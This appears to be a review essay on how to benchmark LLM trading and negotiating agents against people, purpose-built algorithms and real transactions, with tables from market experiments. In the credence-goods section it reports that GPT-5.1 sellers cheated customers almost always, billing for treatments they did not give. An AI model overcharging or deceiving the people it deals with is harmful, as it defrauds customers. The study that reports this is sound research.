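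Of the 20 model averages, 11 are below the winning number and 9 are above it. A model can guess lower than people do and still guess too high to win. "Too smart" fairly describes Llama 4 Maverick, which guessed too low every time, but not the other models. Sixteen of the 20 averages are closer to the winning number than the average human guess.

Newer models have not mastered the game. In Huang and colleagues' sessions, the best win rate was 17%, about what an average player would win in a group of six. More reasoning did not help. GPT-4.1, which answers without reasoning first, was one of the two models that reached 17%, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol had win rates of 8% and 10%.

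Alekseenko and colleagues mixed the two purposes in their prompts. They asked the model to choose a number in a game with a winner, but also told it that it belonged to the same group as its opponents and had the same knowledge and intelligence. A model that guessed 20 against first-year students may have been trying to beat them or to impersonate one. The prompts also didn't mention a prize.

With only two players, the lower number wins, because two thirds of the average always lies below the midpoint between the two numbers. A player who chooses 0 therefore cannot lose, and economists call this a weakly dominant strategy. In an experiment published in 2008, only 10% of students and 37% of an audience at academic conferences chose 0. Alekseenko and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the models' explanations for all 500 two-player answers, and it found none that gave this argument for choosing 0.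 Llama 4 Maverick's choices averaged 0.9 against the conference audience but 18.7 against first-year students, whereas a player who understood the argument would have chosen 0 against both.

Missing the solution is a failure in an LLM agent, though it is realistic in an LLM that stands in for people, who miss it too. The researchers themselves warn against using LLMs as stand-ins. In an interview for *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (Dolan, 2026), they said that AI decisions "should not be interpreted as direct predictions of human behavior".

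### A market that people make efficient

In an experiment Vernon Smith published in 1962, human traders came close to the equilibrium price within a few rounds. They traded in a double auction, in which buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and a trade happens when someone accepts the other side's best offer. Most of the world's large financial exchanges work this way.

Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, reran the experiment with LLM agents. Eleven buyers have values from $0.75 to $3.25 in 25-cent steps, and eleven sellers have costs over the same range. Supply equals demand at a price of $2.00, with six trades. The sixth trade is between a buyer with a value of $2.00 and a seller with a cost of $2.00, so it adds no surplus, and five trades are enough to reach the maximum surplus of $7.50.

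Each market lasted five rounds, and all its traders were copies of one model. In each round, the software picked a trader at random up to 300 times. The chosen trader could improve on the best offer from its own side, accept the best offer from the other side, or pass. The researchers prompted the agents to maximize profit and showed them the full history of offers. They ran each market ten times.

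| Traders | Trades, round 5 | Average price, round 5 | Price dispersion, round 1 → 5 | Efficiency, round 1 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (1962) | 6 | $2.03 | 11.8% → 3.5% | not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 27.6% → 11.7% | 79% → 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 24.7% → 28.1% | 83% → 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 20.1% → 15.6% | 47% → 67% |

Price dispersion is the typical distance between actual prices and $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00. Only the GPT-5.4 mini markets moved steadily toward equilibrium like the human markets, but their final dispersion was still about three times that of the human markets.

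Price dispersion does not measure lost value, because prices only divide the surplus between buyers and sellers. Struski and colleagues give no efficiency for the human traders, but the other figures imply one for round 5. Dispersion was 3.5%, or 7 cents, so none of the six prices could have been 25 cents or more away from $2.00. A buyer with a value of $1.75 or less would therefore have lost money by trading, and so would a seller with a cost of $2.25 or more. If nobody traded at a loss, the six trades were between the right buyers and sellers, and efficiency was 100%. This is one round of one old experiment, but Struski and colleagues note that decades of later research with people found the same convergence.

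The LLM markets fell short mainly because the agents held out for better prices. GPT-5.4 traders improved their offers by a cent at a time and rarely accepted the other side's offer until the two prices had almost met, so many rounds ran out of turns first. Gemini 3.1 Pro traders accepted offers when the gap was still about 50 cents on average, which produced more trades at more scattered prices. GPT-5.4 mini's sellers also moved by single cents, but nearly 40% of its buyers' improvements were larger than 25 cents, which closed the gap faster. A higher limit on turns might well have raised GPT-5.4's efficiency. The agents were told that a limit existed but not what it was, and their prompt included no advice on how to weigh a better price against the risk of no trade. The smallest model did best, but three models are too few to show that size was the reason.

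The result also affects how regulators should interpret prices. Among people, prices that stay above the competitive level can be a sign of collusion, because competition would normally bring them down. Struski and colleagues argue that prices among LLM traders can end up above that level without collusion, so the same prices are weaker evidence of collusion when the traders are LLMs.

### Sellers who know more than their customers

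A car owner who takes a rattling engine to a mechanic usually cannot tell whether it needs a new part or a loose bolt tightened. Economists call such services credence goods, because the customer has to take the seller's word for what is needed. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) used LLM agents to recreate a credence goods market that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter had run with people in 2011.

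Erlei and Meub had GPT-5.1 play four customers and four sellers in a market that lasted 16 rounds, and ran 15 markets per condition. Each customer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and only the sellers can tell which. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer. The expensive treatment costs the seller 6 and solves either problem, while the cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small one. Each seller posts a price for each treatment, and each customer either picks a seller or receives 1.6 for staying away. In the basic version, a seller can give the cheap treatment and bill for the expensive one.

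| Sellers, basic version | Customers who bought | Average price paid | Big problems given the cheap treatment | Customers per active seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 5.35 | 73% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 77% | 4.66 | 100% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximize its own payoff | 67% | 3.95 | 100% | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 100% | 4.37 | 2% | 3.9 |

Human sellers cheated often but not always, while GPT-5.1 cheated almost always or almost never, depending on one sentence in its prompt. It also cheated when the prompt stated no goal. LLM customers mostly bought from the cheapest seller, so a single seller often served most of the market.

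Requiring sellers to bill for the treatment they gave helped with human sellers but did little with these agents. Human sellers' use of the cheap treatment for big problems fell from 73% to 53%, while use by GPT-5.1 sellers with no stated goal stayed at 100%. In theory, the rule works through the sellers' prices. A seller who charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one makes a profit of 1 either way and has no reason to cheat, so customers can spot an honest seller by comparing profit margins.

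The LLM customers responded to the price levels and ignored the margins. In a single-round version, sellers told to maximize their own payoff posted average prices of 5 and 9, which leave a margin of 3 on both treatments, and no customer came. Sellers with no stated goal posted 4 and 7, which make cheating more profitable, and every customer came. A customer who expects the cheap treatment at a price of 4 should stay away, because it works only half the time and the expected gain of 5 − 4 = 1 is less than the 1.6 for staying out.

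Erlei and Meub also report that the basic market was more efficient with GPT-5.1 (47%) than with people (13%). This comparison is unreliable because they measure efficiency as the gain over what everyone would earn without trading, and human sellers received 1.6 for staying idle while LLM sellers received nothing. The combined income of one seller and one customer was almost the same, at 3.65 per round for GPT-5.1 and 3.57 for people. The 3.65 is also hard to reconcile with the cheating. If half the problems are big and all of those get the cheap treatment, a purchase creates 3 on average, so with 77% of customers buying, the combined income should have been about 2.7.

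### Forecasts that move the price

People can also be right to depart from equilibrium because everyone around them does. In an experiment that Heemeijer and colleagues published in 2009, groups of six people forecast a price for 50 periods and earned more the more accurate they were. Their average forecast largely determined the price. In one kind of market, as with shares or houses, high forecasts raised it:

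price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3)

In the other, as with crops that farmers plant in the hope of a good price, high forecasts lowered it:

price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast)

Both formulas leave out a little random noise, and both have an equilibrium price of 60. Suppose five people in the first market forecast 80 and the sixth, who has worked out the equilibrium, forecasts 60. The price is then about 76, so the sixth person misses by 16 and the others by 4. In the second market, a group that forecasts 80 gets a price of 41 and soon corrects its forecasts.

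del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, put GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 into both markets in the spring of 2024. Where high forecasts lowered the price, people settled at 60 within about 10 periods, GPT-4 took 10 to 15, and GPT-3.5 about 25. Where high forecasts raised the price, people and GPT-3.5 produced large swings, while GPT-4 soon settled slightly above 60. In these markets people expected, on average, 67% of the latest price change to repeat itself. GPT-4 followed trends about as strongly and GPT-3.5 more so. In the other market, neither people nor models followed trends.

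This is the closest match with human behavior in any of these experiments, though it depended on the settings. GPT-4 never converged in either market when it could see only its most recent reply, but it did when it could see three or more. The researchers illustrate their results with the settings that seemed to fit people best, so a user with no human data to tune against should expect a weaker resemblance. Both models are also long outdated.

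Whether GPT-4's quick settling is a flaw again depends on the purpose. The model settles too quickly for an economist who wants to study price swings, but most investors would welcome a calmer market.

### Is the difference regular?

If LLM agents always differed from people in the same direction, a firm could correct for it. Teo reviewed fifteen studies from 2022 to 2026 and calls the direction "strikingly consistent", with LLM agents fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people.

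Almost any result would fit that description, because fairness and equilibrium often lead to opposite choices. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both betray. In a 2023 study by Brookins and DeBacker that Teo cites, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%, so the model was more cooperative than people and further from equilibrium. The result also counts against Teo's explanation that LLMs reproduce the textbook solutions of well-known games while people deviate from them, because few games have a better-known solution than the prisoner's dilemma.

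Teo's table includes other exceptions. Llama 3 cooperated less than people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and LLMs did worse than people in games where two players have to coordinate. Two of the studies had no human participants. Teo also lists *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) as evidence that LLMs guess closer to equilibrium than people. But in that paper's experiment, both LLMs chose 50, while people playing against other people averaged 29.

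Results from the laboratory markets are also mixed. In the double auction, LLM traders ended further from equilibrium than people. GPT-5.1's sellers, however, were closer to equilibrium than people in their prices and in how often they cheated, which also made them less fair. In the chip-trading game of Qian and colleagues, people made offers closer to an even split than LLM agents did.

The best-supported finding is that LLM agents vary less than people. Huang and colleagues found this in all the general-purpose models whose spread they compared, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found it among their forecasters. It also has the plainest practical consequence, which is that a thousand copies of one model are more likely than a thousand people to make the same mistake together. Even so, changing the role or prompt can make a single model behave very differently, as with GPT-5.4 mini's buyers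 and sellers.

### Human errors as information about opponents

One objection to the human benchmark is that people do many things nobody wants an agent to copy, such as giving the cheap treatment for 73% of big problems. Even as a minimum standard, the human average is arbitrary because it depends on who is tested. In the guessing game, first-year students averaged 29 and a conference audience averaged 19.

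Defenders can reply that human errors help predict what the other side will do. An agent that knows students guess 36.7 on average can choose 24 and win. An agent that plays the equilibrium guess of 0 misses by 24, twice as much as the average student. On this view the human data describe the agent's opponents, and the agent's score should depend on how well it does against them rather than on how closely it imitates them.

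Models are better at predicting groups than individuals. Across Huang and colleagues' tasks, the average of Claude Opus 5's predictions was within about a quarter of a standard deviation of the human average. But when given a person's earlier rounds in a game and asked to predict the next move, even the best model, also Claude Opus 5, was off by 17.7 points on a 0-to-100 scale. Errors of that size may cancel out for a shop with thousands of customers, but they are more serious for an agent that negotiates with one supplier.

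People may also behave differently when they know that their opponent is an LLM. Barak and Costa-Gomes had 72 students play the two-thirds game in groups of three, for a prize of £3, once against other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude. Against the LLMs, the students' average guess fell from 29 to 23, and more of them chose 0. Those who chose 0 said they expected the LLMs to reason well or to cooperate. They were wrong about the reasoning, since both models chose 50, but they still won because any lower number beats two guesses of 50. Against better players, the same mistake might have lost them the prize. Records of how people deal with one another may therefore be a poor guide to how they will deal with an LLM agent, at least when they know it is one.

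## The case for judging agents against purpose-built algorithms

Once a firm has decided to automate a task, it no longer matters much whether an LLM agent beats the firm's staff. The firm is now choosing between programs and wants to know whether the agent does better than the cheapest one that could do the job. For an investor, that may be a single order for an index fund, and for a shop that restocks every week, a spreadsheet formula.

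Purpose-built programs also provide a scale, from a program that bids at random to an optimizer written for one task. An agent that scores no better than the random bidder has contributed nothing, and the gap between the agent and the optimizer is the performance lost by using a general-purpose model.

### Traders with no intelligence

*The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) describes a course on computerized trading that Sunder taught at Carnegie Mellon University around 1989. His students traded by hand in a double auction and then wrote programs to trade for them. They also wanted to compete against a program of his, so he and Dan Gode wrote one with a one-line strategy. Each seller asked a random price between its cost and $200, and each buyer bid a random price between zero and its value. A market of twelve copies was about 99% efficient, virtually the same as the market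 of students. Sunder and Gode assumed their software had a bug and spent months looking for it.

*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) compared people with two kinds of random bidder. Constrained traders never offered a price that would lose them money, while unconstrained traders picked any price from 1 to 200. The efficiencies below come from a review, *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012).

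| Traders | Efficiency | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| Business students | about 99% | settled near equilibrium |
| Random bidders, constrained | about 99% | moved toward equilibrium |
| Random bidders, unconstrained | roughly 90% | no convergence |

The six-trader market from earlier shows why random bids can do so well. If the traders never trade at a loss and continue until no profitable trade is left, they make either two trades, for the full surplus of 12, or three trades, for a surplus of 10. Efficiency is therefore at least 83%, however badly they bid. The auction also favors the highest bid, which raises the odds of reaching the full surplus. The buyer with a value of 10 bids randomly between 0 and 10, and the buyer with a value of 5 bids randomly between 0 and 5, so the higher-value buyer outbids the other 75% of the time.

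High efficiency in a double auction can therefore come from the market's rules, so it is weak evidence that the traders have good judgment. Low efficiency is more informative. The LLM traders in Struski and colleagues' auction ended at 67% to 91% efficiency, but that was a different market with a limit on turns, so the 99% is only a rough comparison. Profits distinguish people from random bidders better than efficiency does. Gode and Sunder measured how far each trader's profit was from what it would have been at the equilibrium price. This difference tended to shrink from one trading day to the next among people but not among random bidders.

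The computer scientist Dave Cliff objected in 1997 that random bidders find the equilibrium price only when supply and demand have a suitable shape. Suppose six buyers all value a good at 10 and three sellers all have a cost of 2. Buyers outnumber sellers, so the equilibrium price is 10, but random bidders trade at prices scattered between 2 and 10. Foresight's *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, a 2011 review for the UK government that Cliff co-wrote, adds that efficiency would suffer too. It would not suffer in this example, because every trade creates a surplus of 8 at any price. But random bidders divide that surplus wrongly, and a seller may accept 4 for a good worth 10 to every buyer.

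### Programs made for the auction

Slightly more complicated programs do much better for their owners. Cliff's own program, Zero-Intelligence-Plus, adds a profit margin to its cost when selling or subtracts one from its value when buying, and adjusts the margin after watching other traders' offers. Another, by the economists Steve Gjerstad and John Dickhaut, uses recent offers to estimate the chance that someone will accept each possible price, and picks the price with the highest expected profit. If it is buying for someone with a value of 10, and estimates a 40% chance of acceptance for a bid of 5 and 80% for a bid of 6, the expected profits are 2 and 3.20, so it bids 6. The Bayesian agent in the chip-trading game makes a similar calculation. GPT-5.4 apparently did not make one, and improved its offers a cent at a time until rounds ran out.

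In *Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction* (2001), Das, Hanson and colleagues at IBM had people trade against both programs. They ran six sessions with equal numbers of people and programs, and slowed the programs down so that people had time to act. The fast version woke about once a second and whenever anyone made an offer, while the slow version woke about every five seconds and after each trade.

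The programs did better than people in all six sessions. According to the Foresight review, they earned 10,381 on average and people 7,358. The programs seem to have had somewhat better values and costs, so it is fairer to compare each group's earnings with what it would have earned if every trade had taken place at the equilibrium price. People earned 87.6% of that amount and programs 102.6%. (A group can exceed 100% by trading at better prices than the equilibrium, at the other side's expense.) The result surprised the researchers because people and programs had each come close to perfect efficiency when trading among themselves.

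The programs' lead may have come partly from speed and from the design of the experiment. In the IBM sessions, all traders received their orders at the same moment. The programs were less clearly ahead in ten sessions that the Foresight team ran with orders arriving gradually. In some of those sessions, finance professionals competed for an iPad.

A simple program can also beat more sophisticated ones. In a contest at the Santa Fe Institute in the early 1990s, the winning program waited until other traders had brought bids and asking prices close together, or until time was running out, and then took the deal. It beat programs that used statistical forecasts and machine learning. But in a market made up only of its copies, every trader waits and almost nothing happens until the end.

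### Trying new suppliers

An agent that buys the same part every week has to decide when to try an unfamiliar supplier. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after slot machines with different unknown odds. The agent sees only the payoff of the option it chooses, so if it always picks the one with the best record so far, it may never discover a better one.

One standard solution, the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, gives each option *i* a score and picks the highest:

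score = average payoff + *c* × √(ln(*t* + 1) / *n*)

where *t* is the number of choices so far, *n* the number of times the agent has tried option *i*, and *c* a constant that sets how much to explore. Suppose supplier A delivered on time in 55 of 100 orders and supplier B in 2 of 4. With *c* = 1, A scores 0.55 + 0.22 = 0.77 and B scores 0.50 + 1.08 = 1.58. The algorithm tries B, whose record is slightly worse but much less certain. Thompson sampling, the other standard solution, draws a plausible success rate for each supplier from what its record allows and picks the higher draw. Starting with no opinion about either, it would choose B about 40% of the time.

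Researchers who test LLMs on bandits tend to treat these algorithms as an upper bound on performance. *DORA Explorer* (2026), which proposes a way to make LLMs explore better, does so because both have mathematical guarantees and cannot return a malformed answer. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) gave LLMs a full record of their past choices in bandits with three and five options, and found that encouraging them to explore efficiently did not improve their results. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) warns that LLM exploration can also become unstable when payoffs are noisy or there are many options. It can also change with temperature, a setting for how random a model's output is. UCB fits in a few lines of code, so an LLM agent would need some other advantage to justify its use on a plain bandit problem.

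### Ordering the right amount of stock

Stock ordering has a known optimum whenever the firm knows its costs and the odds of demand. In the newsvendor problem, a seller orders once, before it knows demand, and throws away whatever it does not sell. With a price *r* and a unit cost *c*, it should order the quantity *q* at which

chance that demand is at most *q* = (*r* − *c*) / *r*

*AIM-Bench* (2025) had LLM agents place orders for 20 rounds of this game. People who play it often start from average demand and adjust too little. The benchmark tests whether LLMs do the same. How much this habit costs depends on the profit margin. One example is Liang and Xu's retailer with high demand, who sells at 60 and faces average demand of 80 with a standard deviation of 10.

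| Unit cost | Best order | Expected profit | Expected profit from ordering 80 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 86.7 | 3,409 | 3,361 | 1% |
| 30 | 80 | 2,161 | 2,161 | none |
| 54 | 67.2 | 375 | 241 | 36% |

A test that used only high-margin goods and measured only profit would miss the problem, because an agent that ignored the margin altogether would still earn 99% of the maximum.

When the unit cost was 30 in Liang and Xu's negotiations, LLM agents settled on 74 units. A spreadsheet with the same information would have calculated 80, though it could not have negotiated the payment.

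### Why short trading contests say little

The simplest stock-trading program buys an index fund and holds it. *StockBench* (2025) let LLM agents trade for four months and found that most beat a buy-and-hold return of 0.4%, several with returns above 2%. They also had smaller peak-to-trough losses. However, researchers can seldom distinguish skill from luck, or from the gains of holding stocks in a rising market, in contests like this one.

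*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) measures the size of these problems. Beta is how strongly a portfolio moves with the market, and alpha is the return left after subtracting what the portfolio's exposure to the market and to common investment styles would have earned. Even with about a year of daily prices, the typical standard error of an agent's alpha was 7.2 percentage points a year, so an agent would need an alpha of about 14% a year to stand out from chance. The error is larger over shorter periods, so the agent would need about 25% a year over four months and more than 30% over the 50 days of *LiveTradeBench* (2025), which had agents trade live markets.

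Reporting only the best agent's result also tends to overstate skill, because luck helps decide which agent comes first. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average. If such differences follow a bell curve, the luckiest of twenty identical agents should finish more than 8 points above their average.

Another weakness of tests on past prices is that the model may have read about those prices. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, against 53% for always guessing the more common direction. A test can also leak future information if it matches headlines to prices by date alone. A simple rule that bought on good earnings news and sold on bad appeared to earn 0.32% per trade in 2026, but many of the headlines had appeared after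 the market closed. When the test showed each headline only after its minute of publication, and the rule traded at the next opening price, it lost 0.067%.

### Agents against an index fund

Wang's own test controls for much of this. Six small and mid-size models made weekly decisions about 56 large US stocks in three periods. Headlines were timed to the minute, and about half the runs disguised company names and dates. The table shows average returns in the disguised runs, and its last column compounds the returns over the three periods.

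| | 2026, rising | 2022, falling | 2020, crash and rebound | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% | +36% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% | +19% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% | +12% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% | +11% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | +10.6% | +8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% | +5% |
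| S&P 500 fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% | +7% |
| Equal stake in all 56 stocks | +11.4% | −12.4% | +40.1% | +37% |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% | +87% |

Five of the six models beat the index fund over the three periods combined, but the choice of stocks favored them. The 56 stocks belong to companies that are large today, so anyone restricted to that list in 2020 had some advantage from hindsight. Buying all 56 beat every model. The trend-following rule, which had the same advantage, also beat every model overall, though five of the six models beat it in 2022.

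The agents lost less than the market in 2022 mainly because they kept about half of their money out of stocks. That might suit a cautious client, but a client can hold cash without an LLM. The same caution was expensive in 2020, when the agents had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak, 14% at its low, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so a large average advantage is unlikely, though the test could have missed a single good agent. Wang also built a kind of zero-intelligence stock picker by replacing the stock in each decision with a random one from the same sector on the same day. An agent without skill would rank at the 50th percentile of these random choices on average, and the LLM agents ranked at the 54th. Active models tended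 to buy stocks with good news, but two of them earned about as much when they received no news or another company's news.

The models were not the strongest available, and their prompt suggested no trading strategy. The results are therefore better evidence of what an ordinary customer gets from an inexpensive model than of the best agent anyone could build.

### What investors are getting

Ordinary customers now have such agents. Robinhood (2026) announced in September that more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for outside agents since May, before it offered its own. Customers can run Robinhood's agents on GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 4.8, according to 金融界's *Robinhood发布可离线自动交易的AI智能体，面向近3000万普通投资者* (2026), an article on a Chinese finance site. Wang did not test any of these three models.

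The closest evidence on what users earn comes from cryptocurrency trading. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) follows two large groups of agents that users set up themselves. In February and March, 3,505 agents traded real money in twelve novelty coins for 21 days. From June to August, a second group traded contracts on crypto prices, mostly with pretend money at live prices. Neither group showed any ability to predict whether prices would rise or fall. The second group also lost money and did worse than a benchmark of retail traders.

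An index fund may still be too strict a standard for some customers. Most people who trade individual stocks lose money or trail the market, as Advisor Perspectives' *Robinhood's AI Agents Won't Help You Beat the Market* (2026) points out. An agent that slightly trails the index could be an improvement for a customer who would otherwise pick stocks badly, though it would leave one who would otherwise have held the index worse off.

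### Who supplies the structure?

Comparing LLMs with purpose-built programs can be unfair to the LLMs, because people have already solved part of the problem for the programs. Someone has defined the options and the scoring for the UCB algorithm, and supplied the odds of demand for the stock-ordering formula. An LLM agent has to work these out from a description, and can adapt when the description changes. Suppose a supplier delivered 90 of 100 orders on time and then its factory burned down. Basic Thompson sampling assumes a constant success rate, so its estimate for that supplier would fall to 50% only after 80 failures in a row. An LLM agent that can read the supplier's email about the fire could stop ordering the same day.

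Programs also take work to write. Sunder's students, mostly business students with a few computer scientists, found it hard to turn their ideas about trading into code. A fair comparison would count that work and give the program only the information the firm has.

But firms often have much of this structure. A retailer knows its costs and past sales, and an investor knows that index funds exist. A firm that has the structure can also have an LLM write the program once and then let the program make the decisions. *SabreAgent* (2026) uses language models this way for inventory control, and the title of *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) makes a broader claim for operations research, the mathematics of business decisions. Alternatively, the firm can set the rules and let the agent apply them. When Wang added an instruction to hold 30% cash in uncertain markets, GPT-5.6 Luna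 reduced its share in stocks in all six comparisons, by 30 points on average, and its portfolio's largest fall from a peak shrank by 9.4 points.

Purpose-built algorithms are least useful as a benchmark where nobody has written one for the task, as with a contract whose price depends on delivery dates, warranties and the supplier's recent messages. A random bidder would be too weak a standard, and an optimizer might cost more to build than the contract is worth, so the firm has to compare the agent with its own purchasing staff.

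## The case for judging agents in real transactions

Experienced purchasing staff know things about their firm that nobody has written down, such as which supplier the factory manager distrusts and which delivery dates can slip. An agent starts without that knowledge. Most experiments so far don't show this difference, because the researchers told each agent what its principal wanted, just as Smith gave his traders cards with their values on them. Assigning values makes results easy to score, but it leaves out learning what the principal wants, which may be the hardest part of acting for someone.

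Advocates of judging agents in real transactions want tests with real goods, real money and users who have their own tastes. An agent may bargain perfectly for a buyer who values a good at exactly 10 and still do badly for one who cannot say whether a used bicycle is worth $40 or $80 to her. Some people in real markets also lie, joke or forge documents, which laboratory markets seldom allow.

### A week of trading employees' belongings

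Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let agents buy and sell their belongings for a week in December 2025. Each employee first talked for less than ten minutes with Claude, Anthropic's LLM, about what they would sell, what they might buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Their answers went into the agent's prompt. Each employee had a budget of $100. Afterward, Anthropic paid them that amount, plus their sales and minus their purchases, as a gift card.

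The agents traded in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Software picked one agent at a time at random, and that agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal in ordinary language. The agents made deals without consulting the employees, who could not step in. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to hand over the goods. About a third of the listed items sold. When Anthropic asked participants whether they would pay for such a service, 46% said yes.

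One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had judged his taste correctly but did not know he had the board. A test that assigns buyers a value for each item could not have caught this mistake, because the assigned value already takes into account what the buyer owns.

### Isolating the effect of the model

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time, with the same people, goods and instructions. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants knew that there were several markets, but not how they differed or which one was real. After they filled in a survey, Anthropic revealed that the real market was one of the two with only Opus agents.

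The mixed markets allow a comparison of the same person's results with each model. Suppose Ann owns things that many colleagues want and would make eight deals with Opus or six with Haiku, while Ben would make four with Opus or two with Haiku. If Ann gets Haiku and Ben gets Opus, the Haiku user makes more deals, and a simple comparison wrongly ranks Haiku above Opus. If each of them has Opus in one market and Haiku in the other, each makes two more deals with Opus. Their goods, prices and instructions stayed the same, so these cannot explain the difference. Chance decided who got which model in which market, so one model is also unlikely to have consistently had easier conditions.

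The estimated difference between models in the number of deals depends mainly on people who switched models between the two mixed markets, because those who had the same model in both provide little information about it. Each p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model had no effect.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
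| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
| Price received, 44 items that each model sold once | +$3.64 | 0.011 |
| Price received, all items that sold at least twice | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid, all items that sold at least twice | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The average price was $20.05, so the better model was worth about 12% to 13% of the price to either side. Each person in the real market took part in 5.4 deals on average, so at roughly $2.50 a deal, a weaker agent would have cost its principal about $14, in addition to the deals it failed to make. The price gap was larger for some items. In a market with only Opus agents, a broken folding bike sold for $65, while in a mixed market a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38.

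If both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the estimated price rises by only $0.23, because the seller's gain of $2.68 and the buyer's saving of $2.45 almost cancel. Much of a principal's gain from a stronger agent therefore comes from having a better agent than the other side. Prices only divide the surplus, so these figures are not evidence that stronger agents create more of it. The extra deals that Opus agents made might be, unless they replaced deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made.

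Some of the published comparisons are less careful than those in the table. Opus agents sold items to Haiku agents for $24.18 on average, and to other Opus agents for $18.63. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 that buyers saved with Opus when the researchers compared prices for the same item. The rest of the gap probably reflects which goods were sold, or chance. Anthropic acknowledges that even the same-item estimates may be too high, because only completed deals have a price and Opus agents may have been better at finding good opportunities.

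Both models come from the same company, but in Liang and Xu's negotiations between models from different providers, a model's tier did not reliably predict the winner.

### What 28 people can show about noticing

Anthropic also concluded that people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. It based this on the survey, in which participants ranked their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents.

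The survey was too small to show whether people preferred what Opus got them. If they had no preference between the models' results, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 11 would occur about a third of the time. But the result is also compatible with anywhere from roughly 40% to 80% of users preferring Opus's results. At least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer the same model's results for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Even if 70% of all users preferred the stronger agent's results, a survey of this size would miss that preference almost half the time.

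The fairness ratings are similarly weak evidence. An average near 4 could mean that most deals were fair, or that deals unfair to buyers offset those unfair to sellers. People may also consider a price fair without knowing they could have gotten a better one. A seller can think $38 is reasonable for a broken bike that another agent would have sold for $65.

Another reason not to assume that the 11 people who preferred their Haiku results missed something is that only the owner can judge what an item is worth to them. Anthropic describes the Opus users' outcomes as "objectively better", but the objective measures are the number of deals and the prices. Someone who paid $3 more for a lamp she loves did better than someone who got a bargain on a lamp he will never use. The rankings may therefore measure the agents' success better than the prices do, though far less precisely. Smith's cards avoided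 this problem by assigning each trader a value for the item, which real preferences don't provide.

People may still plausibly fail to notice a weak agent. Outside an experiment, a user sees one set of results instead of four, so they have less to compare.

### Instructions to bargain hard

In their interviews, some participants asked for a friendly agent and others for a tough one. One wanted an agent that would "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the participants who had asked for aggressive bargaining.

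Agents for aggressive buyers and sellers had no statistically significant advantage on any measure. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and after the researchers adjusted for that, the difference was about $1. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than others (p = 0.778). The agents could follow instructions about style, however. One employee asked his agent to act as an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout its negotiations.

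Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because models were assigned at random but participants chose their own instructions. Comparing instructions therefore also means comparing different people with different goods. The estimate is also imprecise. The effect of aggressive bargaining was $0.56 with a p-value of 0.778, which implies a standard error of about $2, so the data would also fit a saving of $3 per item, more than buyers saved by having Opus. Anthropic notes that other researchers have found that prompts do change results.

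### Ten books and a five-minute chat

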